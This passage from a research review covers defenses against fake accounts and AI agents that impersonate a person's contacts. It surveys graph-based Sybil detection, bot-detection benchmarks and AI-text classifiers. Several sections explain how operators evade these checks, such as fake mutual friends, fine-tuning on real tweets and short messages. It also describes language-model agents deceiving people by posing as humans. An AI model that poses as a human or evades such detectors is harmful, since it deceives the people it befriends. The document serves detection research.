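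Cao and colleagues object that jumping back gives too much trust to any fakes near the seed and too little to real people far away. When they tested a similar method, EigenTrust, on a simulated network with 10,000 real accounts, more than 9,400 of those accounts had so little trust per link that it didn't distinguish them from the fakes. Alvisi and colleagues accept the narrower reach. They doubt that any method can sort a whole network and would rather give each user a reliable list of accounts in their own community, which is roughly what a person who wonders which contacts are real wants.

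The methods may differ less than their designers thought. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other schemes on an artificial network made of two tight groups of 256 accounts. Starting from a trusted account in one group, all four schemes ranked most of that group above the other, but they agreed very little on the order within each group. In effect, each scheme finds the community around the trusted account and ranks everyone else low, including any real people in the other group.

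SybilRank places its seeds in many communities. Cao and colleagues simulated a network with a core community and four others that had few links to it, and SybilRank separated real accounts from fakes better with ten seeds in each community than with all 50 in the core. The researchers had people inspect candidate seeds by hand, but language models have made fake profiles harder to recognise. Every method the researchers tested also did worse when attackers placed their attack edges close to a seed.

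### One surrounded person

None of these researchers set out to protect someone whose friends are mostly fake, so applying their methods to that case takes some arithmetic. Suppose the person with 100 contacts belongs to the New Orleans Facebook network. Each of the 80 fakes is linked to 50 other fakes and only one real person, the victim, for a total of 51 links.

A random walk from the victim enters the fake group on its first step with probability 80/100. It can leave the group only by returning to the victim, which happens with probability 1/51 at each step, so it stays for 51 steps on average. After ten steps, about 76% of these walks are among the fakes and 22% are among other real accounts.

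If the victim used SybilLimit's basic test, about 690 of the 904 sampled links would lie within the fake group, which has only about 2,000 links. Each fake's sample would come mostly from the same 2,000 links, so the two samples would almost certainly share a link. A real account's sample would come from the whole Facebook network, and the victim's remaining 200 or so links would have about a 20% chance of including one of its links, compared with 63% for an ordinary verifier's full sample. The victim would therefore accept nearly all the fakes and reject most real people.

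Personalised PageRank fails in the same way. With a 15% chance of jumping back to the victim at each step, a random walk from the victim spends about two-thirds of its time among the fakes. Each fake gets roughly ten times as much trust per link as a real friend who has 100 links. A list meant to show the victim whom to trust would therefore have the fakes at the top.

Some accounts make bad starting points, or seeds. Yu and colleagues exclude a small fraction of honest accounts, most of them close to attack edges, from their guarantee and offer them only weaker protection that they cannot prove. Alvisi and colleagues call seeds on the border of the fake region "unlucky". When a company picks seeds from millions of accounts, a few unlucky ones do little harm. But someone checking their own contacts would naturally start from their own account, which is an unlucky seed if AI agents have replaced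 those contacts.

The fakes are easier to detect from outside the victim's circle of contacts. Suppose Facebook ran SybilRank from seeds spread widely among other real accounts, and that trust had already settled at one unit per link among them. The victim's 20 real friends would pass the victim 20 units in each round, and the victim would pass four-fifths of that to the fakes. After ten rounds, the victim would hold about 0.22 units per link and the fakes about 0.03. The fakes would correctly rank far below ordinary users, but so would the victim. A company that suspended everyone below some cut-off might therefore shut out the person it was trying to help. Even if it took a milder measure, it would need another way to tell the victim apart from the fakes.

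A low rank proves little. The fakes' link counts total 80 × 51, or 4,080, and 80 links leave the group, so its conductance is 80/4,080, or about 0.02. That is close to the 0.020 that Alvisi and colleagues estimated for the Facebook network before they added any fakes. If we count the victim as part of the group, only the 20 links to real friends leave it, and the conductance falls to 20/4,180, or about 0.005. An algorithm that searches for cut-off groups would therefore tend to put the victim in with the fakes.

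Small groups this isolated are common among real people. In *Community Structure in Large Networks*, Leskovec, Lang and colleagues (2008) studied more than 100 networks, including friendships, emails and web pages. They found many tight groups of up to about 100 members with few links to the rest of the network, and in most networks the most isolated group was connected by a single link. The lowest conductances they plotted ranged from about 0.01 down to 0.00001. On Epinions, a product review site, more than half of the 75,877 members were outside the network's well-connected core. The victim and the fakes, a group of 81 accounts with a conductance of 0.005, would not stand out.

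The 80 fakes stand out because every path between them and the rest of the network runs through the victim. If the victim closed their account, the whole group would be cut off from the network. The victim could notice this without an algorithm by opening the contacts' friend lists, if they are public, and finding that the 80 people all seem to know each other and nobody else apart from the victim.

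Yet a migrant who connects two communities can have exactly the same friendship graph as the victim. She might have 20 friends in her new country and 80 in her home village who use the site only to keep in touch with her and each other. *Neighborhoods are good communities* (2011), a paper on finding groups in networks, discusses people who bridge separate groups and notes that they run against homophily, the tendency to befriend people like oneself. To tell the villagers from fakes, an investigator would need evidence from outside the friendship graph, such as when the accounts first appeared.

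Some of the villagers would probably have a cousin or an old classmate elsewhere, so a group of 80 with no other outside links deserves a closer look. An operator can remove even that sign by having each fake befriend five strangers, which would give the group 480 outside links and a conductance of about 0.11, several times that of many real communities. The most successful invented profile in Bilge and colleagues' experiment had 40% of its friend requests accepted. At that rate, each fake would need to send about 13 requests to make five friends.

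### Eclipse attacks and counting links

Surrounding one person with fake contacts resembles an eclipse attack on a computer network more closely than it resembles mass fakery. In a peer-to-peer network, each computer exchanges data only with a small set of neighbours, so hostile computers that fill the set can block or alter almost everything their victim sends and receives. *Eclipse Attacks on Overlay Networks*, by Singh, Ngan and colleagues, points out that this doesn't require many false identities, because computers find new neighbours by asking the ones they have, and hostile computers recommend each other. In simulations where 20% of the computers were hostile, they came to fill more than 70% of the other computers' neighbour places in a network of 1,000, and more than 80% in a network of 5,000. Friend suggestions on a social network could have a similar effect, since the first few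 fakes in a person's circle have mostly other fakes as friends.

Singh and colleagues propose to stop such attacks by limiting how many links each computer may have, because a minority can fill most of the places in a network only if its members have far more links than average. Suppose 20% of computers are hostile and no computer may have more than the average number of links. The hostile computers then have one link for every four places that the others need to fill, so they can take at most 25% of those places. In general, if a fraction f of computers is hostile, they can take at most f/(1 − f) of the others' places.

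To enforce this limit, each computer regularly asks its neighbours for a list of every computer that links to them. It drops a neighbour whose list is too long or doesn't include the computer that asked. A neighbour with too many links could cheat by sending a shortened list that includes the asker, so the question goes through a third computer that hides who is asking. The cheat must then guess which names to leave out. Since the third computer may be hostile, each audit consists of 24 questions, and a neighbour has to answer at least 12 correctly. Singh and colleagues calculate that, if no more than a quarter of computers are hostile, an audit wrongly blames an honest neighbour about 0.2% of the time and catches a neighbour that exceeds the limit by a fifth at least 95.9% of the time. In a simulation with 2,000 computers, auditing reduced the hostile share of neighbours from around 40%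 to below 25% within two hours.

The 25% limit is an average, however, so a few computers could still have only hostile neighbours. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on a small set of victims may escape the audit, because the attackers don't need unusually many links. They call defending against such local attacks an open problem. In their setting, attackers must at least be close to the victim in the physical network, because computers prefer neighbours that respond quickly, whereas online friends can be anywhere.

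Social networks also have no sensible limit on the number of links per account. Users in the New Orleans network have 26 links on average, but some have hundreds. A limit strict enough to catch the fakes, with 51 links each, would also catch the victim, who has 100. The operator could stay under the limit anyway by giving the fakes fewer links to each other.

Counting links would work against an operator who reused accounts. If the same 80 agents surrounded 1,000 people, each agent would have 1,000 victims as friends, which any audit would reveal. But if accounts are easy to open, the operator can create 80,000 and assign 80 to each person, so that each account needs only one link to a victim. In *Defending against Eclipse attacks on overlay networks*, Singh, Castro and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every computer has a certified identity and that an attacker can't easily obtain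 many. Most social networks require far less proof of identity to open an account.

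## How well have friendship-network methods worked in practice?

Around 2011, researchers studied fake accounts in the full friendship graphs of two large social networks, Tuenti in Spain and Renren in China. SybilRank, a friendship-network method, found large numbers of them on Tuenti. Most of the known fakes on Renren had no links to each other, so they formed no separate groups for such a method to find.

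### Large groups of fakes on Tuenti

Tuenti had about 11 million users and 14 full-time employees who dealt only with fake accounts. These employees relied on user reports, about 12,000 a day, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on a snapshot of the whole network from August 2011, which contained 1.4 billion friendships. To choose seeds, they split the network into 595 communities and inspected four accounts in each. They also removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, because some of these were well-kept fakes, and set aside very new users, whose few friends would have made them look suspicious.

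The researchers then inspected accounts from the bottom of the ranking upwards. The lowest 2,000 were all fake. Further up, they checked 100 random accounts in each block of 50,000. All 100 were fake in the lowest block, and about 90% were fake across the lowest four blocks. In higher blocks, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

Cao and colleagues estimated that Tuenti's staff would take about 570 hours to check the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts and would uncover about 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours. But about 20,000 of the lowest-ranked accounts belonged to real people, so Tuenti could not simply suspend them all.

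The published figures don't include how many fakes SybilRank missed. The researchers estimated the number by sampling the whole network, but a confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing it. They acknowledge that fakes with many real friends can rank high.

### Scattered fakes on Renren

Yang, Wilson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, examined more than 660,000 fake accounts that Renren had banned. The paper gives both 70% and 80% as the share that had no link to any other fake. The rest formed about 7,000 connected groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members. The largest group had 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among them and 9.8 million links to real users. Its conductance was therefore about 0.97, whereas that of a group nearly cut off from real users would be close to zero.

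Even the few links between fakes on Renren seem to have been accidental. An operator who wanted fakes to make each other look respectable would link them before approaching real users, but these links formed at random points in an account's history. Yang and colleagues found a likely explanation: operators used software that sought out popular users. Successful fakes became popular, so the software sometimes sent them requests from other fakes, and fakes accepted almost every request.

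Differences between the two networks help explain the results. Tuenti admitted new members by invitation only, so every fake started out with a link to whoever had invited it. The researchers also found their fakes differently. Cao and colleagues looked at the bottom of a ranking designed to put poorly connected accounts there, so they would have found such accounts whatever Tuenti's other fakes looked like. Most of Renren's fakes had been found through older methods, such as spam filters and user reports, which don't depend on how an account's friends are connected.

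Renren is therefore probably the better guide to how fake accounts connect when nobody selects them by their links. But its fakes were mostly spammers seeking the largest possible audience. An operator who wants to surround one person doesn't need to befriend thousands of others.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on the New Orleans Facebook network, giving each fake many links to real users and none to other fakes. They then measured how often a randomly chosen real account ranked above a randomly chosen fake. A perfect method would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5.

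| Method | Chance that a real account outranked a fake |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, a relative of SybilLimit | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | 0.44 |
| Personalised PageRank | 0.37 |
| Mislove's algorithm, which searches for cut-off groups | 0.34 |

Every method did worse than guessing, probably because a fake with friends all over the network is only a few steps from everyone, while a real person in a small, remote community is much harder to reach. Personalised PageRank was almost perfect against a different attack on the same network, in which 10,000 fakes were linked to each other and had 50,000 links to real accounts. Its accuracy therefore depends on how the operator arranges the links.

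### A simple rule and how to get round it

Yang and colleagues had more success detecting fake accounts by how they made friends. On Renren, real users had an average of 79% of their friend requests accepted, compared with 26% for fakes. Real users' friends were also more likely to be friends with each other. Among an account's first 50 friends, the average clustering coefficient was 0.0386 for real users and 0.0006 for fakes.

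The researchers turned these differences into a rule that flags an account if it sends more than 20 friend requests in a set period, fewer than 50% of them are accepted, and its clustering coefficient is below 1/100. On a test set of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real users, the rule caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. A more complex machine-learning classifier did about equally well. Renren adopted a version that adjusts its own thresholds and used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

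Renren's existing methods had already caught all 1,000 fakes, which made the test easier and the result weak evidence about fakes that those methods missed. A false positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag 600,000 people on a network of 120 million, so the version that Renren adopted must have made fewer mistakes. Complaints offer some evidence that it did. During two weeks in December 2010, Renren received about 1.5 complaints for every 100 bans, and nearly half of those complaints concerned accounts that were fake. The figure leaves out real users who gave up without complaining.

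An operator can satisfy the rule by having fake accounts befriend each other. Roughly two fake friends for each real one are enough. Suppose a fake sends 100 requests to strangers and 26 accept, the rate seen on Renren. If it also sends requests to 48 other fakes and all accept, its acceptance rate rises to 74 out of 148, or 50%. If those 48 fakes are also friends with each other, its clustering coefficient rises to about 0.42, far above the threshold.

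When strangers are warier, the operator needs more fake friends. If only one stranger in ten accepts, a fake that sends ten requests to strangers needs other fakes to accept eight more to reach 9 out of 18. Alvisi and colleagues arrive at a similar figure, seven. They see this as a benefit of the rule, because it pushes operators back towards tightly linked groups of fakes, which the graph methods can find, so they recommend using several kinds of check together. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) tried such a combination in the journal version of their paper. They added friend-request statistics to a search for communities and could then detect fakes that worked together to evade the original rule.

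An operator can also avoid the rule by sending fewer than 20 requests. Copying real people's profiles may help too. Bilge and colleagues' cloned profiles had more than 60% of their requests accepted, so they would have passed the 50% test even without fake friends.

### Real networks mix slowly

SybilLimit's guarantee depends on random walks spreading through the real part of a network within about ten steps. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim calculated how many steps the walks need. To come reasonably close to an even spread over the links, a walk from the worst starting point needed at least 100 to 400 steps on samples from Facebook and YouTube and on DBLP, a database of co-authors. On the blogging site LiveJournal, it needed 1,500 to 2,500. Walks from most other starting points spread faster, but usually more slowly than the guarantee requires.

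Longer walks weaken SybilLimit's guarantee, because it admits roughly one fake per attack edge for each step of the walk. Walks of 400 steps would let in about 400 fakes per attack edge instead of ten. In a network of a million real accounts, the number of attack edges it can withstand would fall from about 100,000 to about 2,500. But with shorter walks, a verifier would reject more real people in remote parts of the network.

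Yu and colleagues' networks mixed fast partly because the researchers had first removed users with few links. Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP and lost about three-quarters of its members. The procedure removes 36% of the accounts in the New Orleans Facebook network, according to Alvisi and colleagues' figures. SybilLimit would treat all of the removed users as fakes or leave them to rely on someone else's account.

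The slow mixing means there is no proof that SybilLimit will work on a given network, but the measurements don't show that it fails in normal use. Mohaisen and colleagues note that its designers' experiments worked with short walks, and they suspect that the theory requires walks to spread more evenly than the method needs.

### Attacks that unfold over time

The proofs also assume a fixed network, although an operator can keep changing accounts and links. Liu, Gao and colleagues found in *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* that such changes can defeat SybilLimit completely.

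A verifier counts the suspects it accepts through each link so that it doesn't accept far more through one link than through the others. The attack defeats this check. The operator gets some fakes accepted through links between real accounts, deletes those fakes, registers new ones in the same places and repeats the process. This raises the counts on those links together, and with them the average. The operator can then send many more fakes through the links it controls without standing out.

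Liu and colleagues simulated an attack on a Facebook network of 46,952 users, where links represented actual interactions. With ten hostile accounts and a total of only 80 attack edges, the number of fakes that the verifier would accept rose with each round. The researchers suggest limiting how often accounts can register, but concede that this would only slow the attack.

SybilRank's results depend on where its seeds are, meaning the trusted accounts it starts from. Someone running fake accounts could let friendships far from the seeds lapse and make new ones closer to them. Liu and colleagues describe this attack but did not simulate it on SybilRank. They simulated a similar attack on SybilInfer, which also starts from a trusted account, using a network of 1,000 real and 1,000 fake accounts. SybilInfer made more errors as the attack went on. A company could reduce the risk by using many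 seeds and changing them regularly.

Researchers had proposed that platforms count only links with real two-way conversation, which would make neglected friendships worthless to the operator of an attack. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that an operator must keep paying for human workers or chatbots to maintain each link to a real person, so the budget limits the number of links.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher found that language models cut the cost of romance scams by more than 90%. If the same saving applied to ordinary friendships, a fixed budget would support more than ten times as many attack edges. Counting only active conversations would also help less, since an agent can write to someone every day.

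### How readily people accept strangers

All of the graph methods assume that attack edges are scarce. In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2012) tested how hard these edges are to get. For eight weeks, they ran a coordinated group of programs that posed as Facebook users. According to the slides *Accelerating Graph Processing on Hybrid Systems*, 100 bots sent about 9,600 friend requests and people accepted 35.7% of them, or about 34 per bot. Boshmaf and colleagues report that the success rate reached 80% in the most favourable cases.

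Facebook's automated defence, the Facebook Immune System, detected only 20% of the bots. Cao and colleagues add that users had flagged nearly all of these. The bots got friend requests accepted without using a language model.

Boshmaf later helped to develop Íntegro, a method that makes use of the people who accept fakes' friend requests. *Improving Detection of OSN Fakes by Predicting Victims*, from LERSSE, a security research group at the University of British Columbia, explains the idea. Operators control what their fakes do but not how real users behave, so a platform can try to predict from real users' activity which of them are likely to have befriended fakes. Íntegro gives less weight to those users' links, so that random walks from a known real account cross into groups of fakes less often.

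*Integro*, the paper that introduced Íntegro, reports that the method outperforms SybilRank as long as its predictions are better than random. In a test at Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank. Íntegro still needs some separation between fakes and real users, but it works better than SybilRank when many real people have accepted a fake's friend request.

### Networks built by language models

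More recent detectors learn to recognise bots from accounts already labelled as human or bot. A graph neural network detector describes each account by a list of numbers, usually based on its profile, posts and activity, and repeatedly combines that list with those of linked accounts. It then learns which combinations are typical of humans or bots.

Friendship-network detectors did well against earlier simulated networks of language-model bots, partly because most of those bots had few or no links and fewer than 2% of pairs could reach each other through any chain of follows. The bots also tended to treat all their neighbours alike, for instance by commenting on everyone's posts.

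Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, built a system called GraphMind to correct both faults. They trained a language model on chains of follows between real Twitter users and on the way people interact with close and distant acquaintances. The model then built a network of 1,000 bots in three stages:

1. The bots formed 50 communities based on their profiles and followed others in their own community.
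2. The system repeatedly picked two bots with no path between them and asked the model for a plausible chain of follows to connect them.
3. Each bot liked, shared or commented on its neighbours' posts, depending on how close the two were supposed to be.

In the finished network, the average distance between two bots was 4.77 steps, compared with 4.7 in a large study of Facebook. A small open model with 1.7 billion parameters generated the network in about 18 hours on a single graphics card.

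They tested detectors on the 1,000 bots and 1,000 real users from TwiBot-20, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts. The detectors had been trained on TwiBot-22, a newer and larger collection. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, GCN, GAT and BotRGCN, on these accounts and on four other test sets. Of the three, only BotRGCN distinguishes between different kinds of link.

| Test set | BotRGCN | GCN | GAT |
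|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22, real Twitter accounts | 81.6% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| OASIS, simulated bots | 82.7% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| EvoBot, simulated bots | 88.5% | 78.1% | 75.7% |
| BotSim-24, simulated bots | 89.9% | 72.7% | 80.3% |
| GraphMind, simulated bots | 72.4% | 61.9% | 76.8% |

BotRGCN's accuracy fell from 89.9% on BotSim-24 to 72.4% on GraphMind, where half the accounts are bots and guessing would give 50%. The bots' training seems to explain much of the drop. When Bu and colleagues left out the part that taught bots to vary their interactions, accuracy rose to 79.8%, and leaving out both parts of the training raised it to 87.5%. But GraphMind's bots were slightly easier for GAT to detect than those of OASIS and EvoBot, so the more realistic network did not make detection harder for every method.

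The comparison between test sets is also rough because the human accounts differ from one set to another, which may explain some of the difference in scores. GraphMind's human accounts came from Twitter and its bots from a simulator, so a detector could in principle separate them using traces of their origin that would not exist on a real platform. Three detectors that use only account details have identical scores on GraphMind and EvoBot to the last decimal, which suggests a copying error.

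Other features of the test favoured the bots. GraphMind learned how people behave from TwiBot-22, the same dataset from which the detectors learned to recognise human accounts. The detectors had not been trained on any GraphMind bots, whereas a platform that caught a few could train its detector on them. The detectors were also weak to begin with. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN had an F1 score of only 58.4 out of 100. This score combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that the detector finds.

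Bu and colleagues say GraphMind also has a size limit. Above about 2,000 bots, the model can no longer process the whole network and starts to produce distorted links. More importantly, the bots mainly built a realistic network among themselves. The researchers note that such a botnet often remains cut off from the wider social graph, however natural it looks inside. SybilRank relies on that separation to detect fake accounts, so GraphMind's bots might do badly against it unless many real people accepted them. Bu and colleagues did not test SybilRank.

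### Applying the results to one person's circle

The implications of these results for the person with 100 contacts depend mainly on whether the 80 fakes also befriend other real people.

If the 80 AI agents have few friendships outside their own group and the victim, the case resembles the one at Tuenti. SybilRank would probably rank all 80 near the bottom, along with the victim. Tuenti's staff would then inspect each account by hand. A reviewer who found an obviously real person among them would have reason to check that person's friends.

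Renren's rule would miss the same 80 fakes. Each needs to send only one request to a real person, far below the limit of 20, and the victim accepted that request. Even if the operator went over the limit, the fakes' links to each other would keep their acceptance rates and clustering coefficients high.

If each fake also has dozens of real friends elsewhere, the case resembles Renren, and the graph methods may do no better than guessing. The victim's friend list could also look ordinary. If the 20 real friends all know each other, but none of the 80 fakes know each other or the real friends, then 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs of contacts are friends. This gives the victim a clustering coefficient of 0.038, close to the average of 0.0386 for real users on Renren.

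In that situation, Íntegro may give a platform a better lead because it starts with the victim. If someone's activity suggests that they readily accept strangers, the platform could examine their contacts first. But if an operator took over the accounts of someone's old friends, the platform would be much less likely to pick that person out, because they need not have accepted anyone new.

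## Can an agent be recognised by how it writes and behaves?

Behavioural fingerprinting classifies an account by its profile, the order of its actions, its writing style and any traces of a language model in its messages, regardless of who its friends are. Methods based on the social graph tend to miss agents whose friendships look ordinary, but behavioural fingerprinting could, in principle, expose them. In tests, detectors have done best on the kinds of bot they were trained on.

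### Bots that exposed themselves

Researchers found one network of bots that used a language model because the bots had posted the model's error messages. When a request breaks OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT may refuse it with a stock phrase such as "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found it in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They inspected 100 of the accounts and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news. In all, 1,140 of the collected accounts linked to at least one of the three sites, and the researchers named this network fox8.

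The sign appeared by accident, because the operator's software posted ChatGPT's refusals without checking them. Of 1,205 such tweets, 81% were refusals to produce harmful content. A simple keyword filter would have caught the refusals, and a model without safeguards would not have produced them. An agent posing as a friend also has less reason to request forbidden content, so it would seldom reveal itself this way.

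Apart from the error messages, the fox8 accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Yang and Menczer tested them with Botometer, a widely used tool trained before ChatGPT existed. It rated Twitter accounts from 0 (human) to 5 (bot) using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and connections. With 2.5 as the threshold, it classified almost none of the fox8 accounts as bots.

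The researchers combined the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older collections. The resulting dataset, fox8-23, is now commonly used to test detectors of bots that use language models.

### How TRACE-Bot works

The method in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) gives each tweet a letter for its type or content, which turns an account's timeline into a string of up to 3,200 letters called digital DNA. It then looks for long stretches of letters that several accounts share. In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to build a detector of spambot groups.

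A string of letters can also help identify a single account as a bot. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a string as one of three inputs to a detector for bots driven by language models.

The first input is the profile, including the name, biography, location, creation date, follower counts and privacy settings.

The second is the sequence of actions. TRACE-Bot writes O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, puts the letters in order of time and compresses the string with zlib. This standard compression program replaces repeated stretches with a short instruction to copy an earlier one. If an account posts, replies and retweets in strict rotation 60 times, its string, OPROPR and so on, has 180 letters, but zlib stores little more than "OPR" and an instruction to keep copying it, which takes under 20 bytes. If the account chose among the three actions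 at random, each letter would carry log₂3, or about 1.58 bits of information, so no program could store 180 of them in fewer than about 36 bytes on average.

TRACE-Bot records the compressed length and the compression ratio, which is the compressed size divided by the original size. A repetitive account therefore has a low ratio, although Wang and colleagues at one point describe the ratio as higher. Regularity doesn't prove automation, since a person who only retweets would produce an even more repetitive string.

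The third input comes from two AI-text detectors. GLTR checks how highly a language model ranks each word given the words before it, and Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of a text with that of alternative wordings. TRACE-Bot runs both on every tweet and keeps only summaries for each account, such as the average score, the spread and the share of tweets above a threshold. It uses these numbers only as supporting evidence, because AI-text detectors make mistakes and careful prompting can fool them.

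An older language model, GPT-2, converts the profile's text into numbers. A small neural network does the same for the remaining data, and a final classifier combines the two.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on fox8-23 and on BotSim-24, the set of simulated bots that Bu and colleagues also used. They trained it on 60% of the accounts in each set, used 20% for adjustments and tested it on the rest. It was 98.46% accurate on fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. They also repeated the tests with some of the inputs missing:

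| Inputs | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Actions and AI-text scores | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

A detector using only the profile did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other, which makes the headline results less impressive than they look. The fox8 profiles commonly mention cryptocurrencies, and the human accounts in fox8-23 come from collections made years earlier. A detector could score well by recognising such differences, even though they are unrelated to language models.

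The third row of the table is probably more relevant to a person's contacts, because impersonated and delegated contacts have a real person's profile. Even someone who invents a contact need not make the same choices as the fox8 operator.

### Do detectors work on bots they were not trained on?

TRACE-Bot was trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset. Someone checking their contacts has no labelled sample of the operator's other agents, so a fairer test would use bots from a different dataset.

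Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, training detectors on 13 older collections of bots and humans and then trying them on fox8-23 and TwiBot-20. They measured performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for bots and humans so that a detector cannot score well by labelling every account human.

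Four traditional methods that use profile data scored between 23% and 36% on fox8-23. A language model that the researchers trained on profile data scored 35%, so the clues that worked well for TRACE-Bot were not enough on their own for this dataset. GPT-5.4-nano, a general-purpose model, scored only 39% when asked for a verdict.

Their own method, MGDIL, reached 94% on fox8-23. It first converts every profile into text of the same format, with a placeholder for missing details, and has a language model summarise the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. Training penalises MGDIL for keeping information that would reveal which collection an account came from, which pushes it towards signs of automation that the collections share.

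MGDIL did less well on TwiBot-20, with a macro-F1 of 77% and an accuracy of 80%, so it mislabelled about one account in five. These results show that detectors can transfer to new bots, but not that they will do so reliably. fox8-23 is also the easier of the two datasets, because its bots belong to a single operator who carelessly let them post refusals.

### How reliable are AI-text detectors on short messages?

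A chat message may be only a few words long, which gives a detector little text to analyse. Yang and Menczer tested an AI-text classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023. It scored how likely a text was to be AI-generated from 0 to 100, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above 60. The researchers averaged the scores for each account and chose the threshold that best separated bots from humans in the fox8-23 dataset. This method labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts as bots, but when the researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier.

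Newer detectors do better when trained on realistic examples. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. They gave the models a description of each user and, in half of the set-ups, some of the user's earlier conversations. They then trained detectors on the imitations and the real messages, and tested them on fox8-23, which was not in the training data.

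The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random bot's message above a random human's. Guessing would give 0.5. To score a whole account, the researchers averaged the scores of all its messages.

| Detector | One message | Whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GECScore, based on grammar corrections | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other AI-written posts | 0.62 | 0.86 |
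| The researchers' best detector for accounts | 0.72 | 0.99 |

No detector worked well on a single message, but small differences became informative when combined across messages. With just 20 messages per account, the researchers' detector scored about 0.97, which should encourage anyone with a long chat history. However, Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the fox8 bots predate today's best models and were relatively easy to spot. Their detectors also did worse when the imitating model was larger or had seen the user's earlier conversations.

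An operator can make detection much harder by training the model on real messages. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets each, for between 3 cents and $26 per model. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was 94.5% accurate on tweets about set topics when half were written by GPT-4o without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the detector's accuracy fell to 49.4%, no better than chance, and people did only slightly better at 54%.

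A detector trained on the fine-tuned model's own tweets was still right 71.6% of the time. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 messages would be right about 98% of the time. But a contact's messages share a style, so the detector may repeatedly mistake someone who writes a bit like a model for one. An operator would also be unlikely to release the fine-tuned model, so nobody else could train a detector on its output. A detector trained on plain GPT-4o's tweets was right only about half the time.

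Long messages can reveal an AI agent, but its operator can avoid this by telling it to be brief. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, though the agents' short messages often resembled human ones.

### Can the underlying model be identified?

Different language models favour different words and phrases. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a classifier correctly identified which of five chat systems had written a text 97.1% of the time. It was still right 88.9% of the time after the researchers shuffled the words, so vocabulary accounts for much of the difference between the systems. But *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that the classifiers needed long texts.

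Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well a classifier could identify which AI model had written an answer. They chose one model from each of eight families, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier identified the correct model for 81% of full answers. Accuracy fell to 56% after another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed capitals, punctuation and formatting. With only 50 words of these altered answers, it fell to between 22% and 27%.

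An agent may be easier to identify from a conversation than from a single answer. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a language model chat with agents built on six different models, mostly about customer service. Their classifier identified the agent's model with 98% accuracy from about five replies. It could distinguish two sizes of the same model 95% of the time. However, the agents weren't trying to pass as human friends, and such results are sensitive to a model's instructions and settings, according to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

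All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of models with no option for a human author, so they would attribute even a message from someone's aunt to a model. This makes them useful mainly when there is already another reason to suspect an agent, for instance to work out which company to ask about it. If the operator uses a privately fine-tuned model, that model may not be on the list.

### What changes in a private chat?

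A detector can use followers, retweets and a timeline when posts are public, but most of that is missing from a private chat. TRACE-Bot's three letters for types of post would be useless there, because every message is a reply to the same person. New letters could represent texts, photographs, voice notes and links, but nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

A private chat offers more text from each contact instead. A close friend may have sent thousands of messages, far more than the 20 that were enough on fox8-23. If the friendship began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the early messages almost certainly came from a person. Comparing later messages with them could reveal a change in style, which might expose an impersonated or delegated contact. An invented contact has no such early messages. A change in style is weak evidence by itself, since people also write differently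 after a new job or a bereavement. A model trained on the old messages might also preserve the style, leaving no change to detect.

The main obstacle is a lack of data. There seems to be no public collection of real private conversations with labels that say which participants were people and which were agents. Without one, nobody can measure how often a detector would wrongly flag someone's real friends. Three existing collections come close in different ways:

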